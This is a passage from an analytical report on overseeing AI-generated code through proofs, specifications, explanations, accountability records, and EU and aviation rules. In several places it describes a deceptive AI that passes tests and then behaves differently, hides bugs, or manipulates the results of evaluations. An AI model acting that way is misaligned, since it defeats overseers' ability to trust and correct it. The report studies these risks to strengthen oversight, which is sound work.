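One objection is that overseers need abilities as well as confidence, because they have to repair the program and predict what it will do. A supporter of the argument can reply that an AI could make the repair and prove the result correct, and that a prediction is just confidence in a property under new conditions. This works if people know which property they need, but after an unexpected failure they often don't. Suppose a model trained on the filtered data is bad at recognising standard legal contracts. The cause might be that the program removed thousands of identical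 contracts, as the specification required. Somebody has to work out that the repetition was useful before anyone can write a better specification, and the proof doesn't help with that. An AI could work it out too, but then people would have to judge its explanation.

The claim that people can write the properties down is the weakest of the three. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a verifier receives only the specification, not the request behind it. Every Dafny example in the paper's data that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

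The best reply is that people can check specifications too, and that specifications are usually much shorter than programs. The tool that *claimcheck* introduces works from two English texts. One is the original request. The other describes what the formal specification guarantees, and was written without sight of the request, so that the request couldn't influence the wording. For the duplicate remover, the two might read as follows:

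- Request: "Remove repeated articles."
- Description of the specification: "Keep every document that differs from all earlier documents by at least one character."

Most people would see the problem with the dated news articles as soon as they read them together. Participants in an expert discussion reported in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expected engineers to do more of this work. They thought engineers need not become experts in formal methods, but would need a deep understanding of specifications and the skill to judge whether these capture what users want. On this view, people have to understand the specification instead of the code. That is much less work when a program has thousands of lines and a one-sentence specification. It doesn't help when nobody can write the specification, as with "the trained model gives honest advice".

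People can also prove narrower properties and leave the rest to other methods. A proof that a program never writes outside its own folder is useful even if nobody can define a good program. But such proofs don't support the general conclusion, because overseers would still need another reason for confidence in everything the narrow properties leave out.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it, and explains why it matters who produced the work. If a murder suspect gives a detailed and consistent alibi, a detective may believe it, partly because most people couldn't invent so much consistent detail. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's review can catch an employee's honest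 mistakes but not bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose.

If a trusted person wrote the statement being proved and the checker works, a checked proof shows that the program meets its specification, even if the program's author was trying to deceive everyone. The trusted base may be faulty, but people have to trust compilers and hardware with human-written code too. A hostile author would probably put harmful behaviour somewhere the specification doesn't cover, so overseers need the right specification even more when they distrust the author.

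### Relying on what other people understand

Supporters of verification can also point out that people already rely on many things they don't understand. Airline passengers can't explain how a jet engine works, and managers approve code they couldn't have written. Dykstra considers a version of this argument, that "no one inspects a coworker's neurons" and that organisations have always delegated understanding to colleagues and suppliers.

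The usual answer is that somebody understands the engine, even if the passenger doesn't. With a program that came out of an automated search, there may be nobody to ask. Dykstra's own answer concerns the arrangements that surround human work:

- A colleague who approves a change can be questioned or punished, whereas an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have assigned the responsibility.
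- Organisations designed their meetings, reviews and audits for the speed at which people work, and agents produce far more than these can handle.
- Anyone who can influence the documents an agent reads may be able to change its conclusions.
- People say "I don't know", whereas current AI systems sound almost equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds.

Verification handles some oversight problems well, but it can't make anyone responsible. A prover can keep up with agents better than a human reviewer can, and a persuasive tone doesn't affect it.

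People also sometimes rely on things that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could rely on it because they had seen its effects in many patients and the molecule had stayed the same. A laboratory that changes its training code every week can't build such a record, because most of its experience comes from earlier versions. Without that record or a proof that covers the property in question, the laboratory needs somebody who understands the code.

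### Hubinger's proposal to examine developers

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes testing whether developers understand the models they have trained. A model might try to deceive its testers by behaving well in every test and differently afterwards. Testers would have to outwit a capable adversary to catch it, while preventing deception during training might be easier. Hubinger therefore wants evaluators to ask developers what sort of model they got and why they got it, and to require them to show more understanding as their models become more capable.

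Hubinger would keep behavioural tests and considers them probably adequate for finding out what a model can do. The follow-up *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) argues that training a model to do a task as well as it can works against any attempt to hide its ability, because hiding it lowers the model's score. But training has nothing to correct in a deceptive model that acts honestly, because that model already gets a good score.

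This case is mainly against relying on outcome tests, and a proof isn't one. A proof that a model never deceives people would largely remove Hubinger's worry about misleading tests. But it would need a precise definition of deception and a way to prove things about a very large network. Gross and colleagues found proofs difficult even for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Hubinger also leaves open how developers should demonstrate their understanding, so a proof could be part of the evidence.

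Hubinger acknowledges that the proposal has a practical problem because nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model. The table lists some possible tests and what is wrong with each. The last two are ideas Hubinger added in comments.

| Possible test | Problem |
|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing, which checks whether the parts of a network named in an explanation are enough to produce its behaviour | The explanation "every part matters" would pass |
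| Auditing games, in which researchers use their tools to tell different models apart | They test the tools, not anyone's understanding of a particular model |
| Predicting how the model will behave on new tasks | Developers could train a similar model and watch what it does |
| Correcting a fault only by removing training data | Probably too expensive, since it means training the model again |
| Explaining every failure that has already happened | It comes too late if a failure is irreversible |

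A critic of rules that require understanding can also argue that people readily believe they understand something when they don't, as many did in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment. Such rules might therefore produce many sincere but mistaken claims of understanding, whereas a proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

Three questions were enough to expose most of the mistaken claims in the experiment, which suggests that an examiner can check developers' claims by asking them for predictions and comparing these with what happens. This is easier for ordinary code than for a trained model. Hubinger wants developers to understand a model well enough to rule out its worst possible behaviour, and good predictions on typical tasks don't show that they can. With a training program, people can often test the worst cases on purpose, such as a damaged file or a gradient of zero. Verification is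 easier to measure than understanding, but that isn't a reason to use it for a task that requires finding an unknown fault.

### Carlsmith on research that nobody can test

Carlsmith asks how people could evaluate alignment research done by AI, and divides research into three kinds. The first aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. The second is ordinary science, which relies on experiments and mathematics. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, which can't rely on either, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith counts formal proof among the strong methods of evaluation and is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check with proofs or experiments.

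Conceptual research is harder because people have a poor record of agreeing about it. This matters for deployment because a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual. Even with a valid proof about the training code, good test results and an explanation of some of the model's behaviour, someone still has to argue that these together make a disaster unlikely, and no prover can check that argument. Mistakes are also more serious than in most research. People can retry a failed training run, but a mistake in a safety case could cause a catastrophe.

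Carlsmith suggests that people who don't understand everything an AI produces might instead gather evidence that it can be trusted. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third. They could train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful even if researchers can't see much of what happens inside the AI. But they fail if the AI is deliberately manipulating the results, which is what worries Hubinger.

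Oversight could also fail without any deception. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is choosing what to measure. Developers can't give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they measure something related, such as honesty in tests. Another is deciding which lines of research deserve more resources. If AI agents do such tasks, their work could contain errors that reviewers consistently miss, and the resulting safety assessment could be convincing but wrong. Proofs would not remove this risk, because people could choose the wrong things to prove or measure.

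### Programs that come with explanations

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI systems that write programs should always explain them too. A non-expert should be able to follow the explanation, and a computer should be able to check that it matches the program and the system's own reasoning. They illustrate the need for this check with a server that should accept only image files ending in ".png". The program tests the file's name but saves the file even if the name fails. An AI that notices the test might call the server safe, and a reader who believed this would be worse informed about the server than one who had read no explanation.

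Their requirement covers both whether an explanation is true of the program and whether it describes how the AI arrived at the program, which an overseer may want to separate. People explained Lion after a search had found it, and the explanation is useful although the search never used it. An overseer who wants to repair a program needs an explanation that is true of the program. Only an overseer who suspects a hidden motive needs to know how the AI reached its decision.

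Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)*, break an explanation into claims that people or tools can check separately. They assume that the AI writing the explanation is completely untrustworthy, so they treat everything it writes as a guess. In their example, a developer asks for a program that scores bank accounts for signs of money laundering, then flags each account, sends it to a person for review, or passes it. The AI divides the claim that the program is adequate into smaller claims. Tools check as many of these as they can, and the developer gets the rest as a checklist.

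| Claim | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| The program can print only seven different reasons for a score | A tool |
| None of the seven reasons is accusatory or speculative | Alice, by reading seven sentences |
| An account never gets a milder decision than one with the same or a lower score | A tool |
| The points for each risk follow good practice | Alice |
| The AI's formal version of the request matches what Alice wanted | Alice |

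If every item is true, the program is adequate. The method works especially well for the printed reasons because a tool can confirm that the list of seven sentences is complete, so Alice doesn't have to imagine everything the program might say about a customer.

The example also shows why the checks are necessary. The claim about milder decisions sounds obviously true, because the program flags accounts that score at least 8 and sends those that score from 4 up to 8 for review. But it makes the decision before rounding the score to two decimal places. Consider two accounts:

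| Account | Points for risks | Points off for mitigating factors | Exact score | Printed score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Flag |
| Second | 6 + 3 | 1.001 | 7.999 | 8 | Review |

The printed scores are equal but the decisions differ, so the claim is false unless something prevents such values. The sample program takes the mitigating points from a separate knowledge base and caps them at 4, but doesn't require them to be whole numbers. A rigorous tool would not confirm the claim, and Alice would then find it on her checklist.

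Alice's own part is harder. She asked for a whole-number score, but the AI's formal version allows any number. Only the last item in the table guards against this change, and she could easily tick it without noticing the problem. The program also adds the same 6 points whether an account has made one payment involving a high-risk country or twenty, and none of the AI's claims covers this. Alice would discover it only by asking whether the listed claims are enough to show good practice. Murphy and colleagues put that question on the checklist, but she needs to know something about money laundering to answer it. They haven't yet tested the method on users.

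Alice could use other AI systems to look for mistakes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models on mathematics that people may not be able to check in full. One model answers a question and others try to find a specific error. If the AI judges disagree, people decide whether the alleged error is real. Someone who couldn't check a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the previous one. Similarly, Alice could confirm the rounding problem from the two accounts above without studying the whole program.

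This method can show that an answer is wrong, but not that it is right. As Marro and colleagues explain, an answer that attracts no successful criticism has survived scrutiny, but stronger critics might have found a mistake. The method is also less suitable for subjective questions, probably including whether a sentence sounds accusatory, because critics may have no short, decisive evidence of an error.

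An AI's explanation is therefore one more thing an overseer has to verify. It can give the overseer understanding if it is true and they can use it to predict what the program will do or to change it safely. People can skip these checks without noticing. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reported skipping a careful review because a summary was confidently worded. An organisation could help prevent this by asking reviewers to predict a few outputs before they approve a program. If their predictions are wrong, either the explanation is false or they haven't understood it.

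### Accountable partial understanding

No single person understands a whole AI system, with or without AI agents. Dykstra thinks organisations should accept this and keep track of who understands what. Understanding is "accountable" in this sense if it meets six conditions, which the table applies to the program that removes duplicates.

| Condition | What the laboratory might record |
|---|---|
| Clear scope and assumptions | The proof covers the output, and assumes the computer has enough memory |
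| Evidence that people can inspect | The specification, the proof and the test results |
| A responsible person | The head of the data team approved the specification |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tested how removing repeated contracts affects the model |
| Possible action | An engineer can restore the old version within an hour |
| Maintenance over time | A change to the compiler or the file format triggers a new check |

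Developers, operators and auditors need different parts of this record, and giving all of it to everyone would make their jobs harder. A developer needs to know why the program changed and what assumptions the change depends on. An operator needs to know what the program is doing now and how to stop it. An auditor needs the claims, the evidence for them and the name of whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty.

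Dykstra also warns against letting an agent produce all the evidence about its own work, for example by writing a program, writing the tests and then summarising the results. The laboratory could instead use tests that the agent can't change. A second AI model adds little independence if it has the same instructions, tools and data. A person who can only press "approve" on a summary becomes what Dykstra calls a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame without being able to judge the decision.

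Auditors could test such a system by changing the file format without warning and measuring how long the record takes to show that the old proof no longer applies. Dykstra calls this delay invalidation latency but reports no measurements of it, and describes the proposal as a framework rather than a finished method.

The six conditions are most useful for deciding whether to deploy a system and answering for that decision. They don't set a minimum level of understanding, so a laboratory could meet all of them with an entry that reads "nobody knows why this optimizer works". The entry would be accurate, and an executive could use it to limit the optimizer to small models, but it wouldn't help an engineer repair the optimizer.

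### What European and aviation rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor how it works. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the original proposal as requiring them to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final wording is easier to meet and better fits what oversight requires, since nobody fully understands a large system.

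BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's guide to the rules, summarises the other four abilities. Overseers must remain aware that people tend to rely on automated systems, interpret the output correctly, be able to ignore or reverse it, and be able to stop the system safely. None of these requires them to know why the designers chose a particular architecture or training method. In this report's terms, the article is mostly about prediction and intervention. Readable code and proofs might help a company to comply, but the article doesn't require either.

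These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

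Companies that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. As of October 2026, the only such standard to have appeared covers quality management, so companies have little official guidance on what "properly understand" means in practice. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing training code for AI models, so a laboratory that lets agents do this work has no duty under Article 14 to have somebody understand the result, unless the system falls under the high-risk rules for another reason.

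Aviation has more detailed rules about the software itself. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough to certify. The most critical software must meet the most objectives. Developers must be able to trace each requirement for the aircraft system through more detailed software requirements to the code, and back again. They must also link the requirements to tests.

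Some requirements don't come directly from a higher one. Suppose an aircraft needs a display that shows altitude, and the engineers decide that the computer should restart if the display program stops responding for a tenth of a second. DO-178C calls the restart a derived requirement. The developers have to record the reason for it and pass both to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, who may notice that a restart during landing would leave the pilot with a blank screen. The recorded reason helps these people assess the requirement even though they didn't write the program and may never read it.

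The standard also helps people find functions that nobody asked for. For critical software, developers measure which parts of the code run during tests based on the requirements. If a part never runs, they have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose, in which case they normally remove it. DO-178C's supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, but they still need traceable requirements and reasons.

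Code from a program search would be hard to fit into this system. Nobody could have traced the useless lines in Lion's original program to a requirement. Rule c14 would be harder, because its strange third line does affect which bin it chooses. A developer could write a derived requirement that says "subtract the previous bin's score" and justify it with "this version scored best in the search". That would truthfully explain where the line came from, but it wouldn't help a safety assessor work out when the line might cause trouble. An AI could supply a better-sounding reason, but somebody would then have to check whether it was true.
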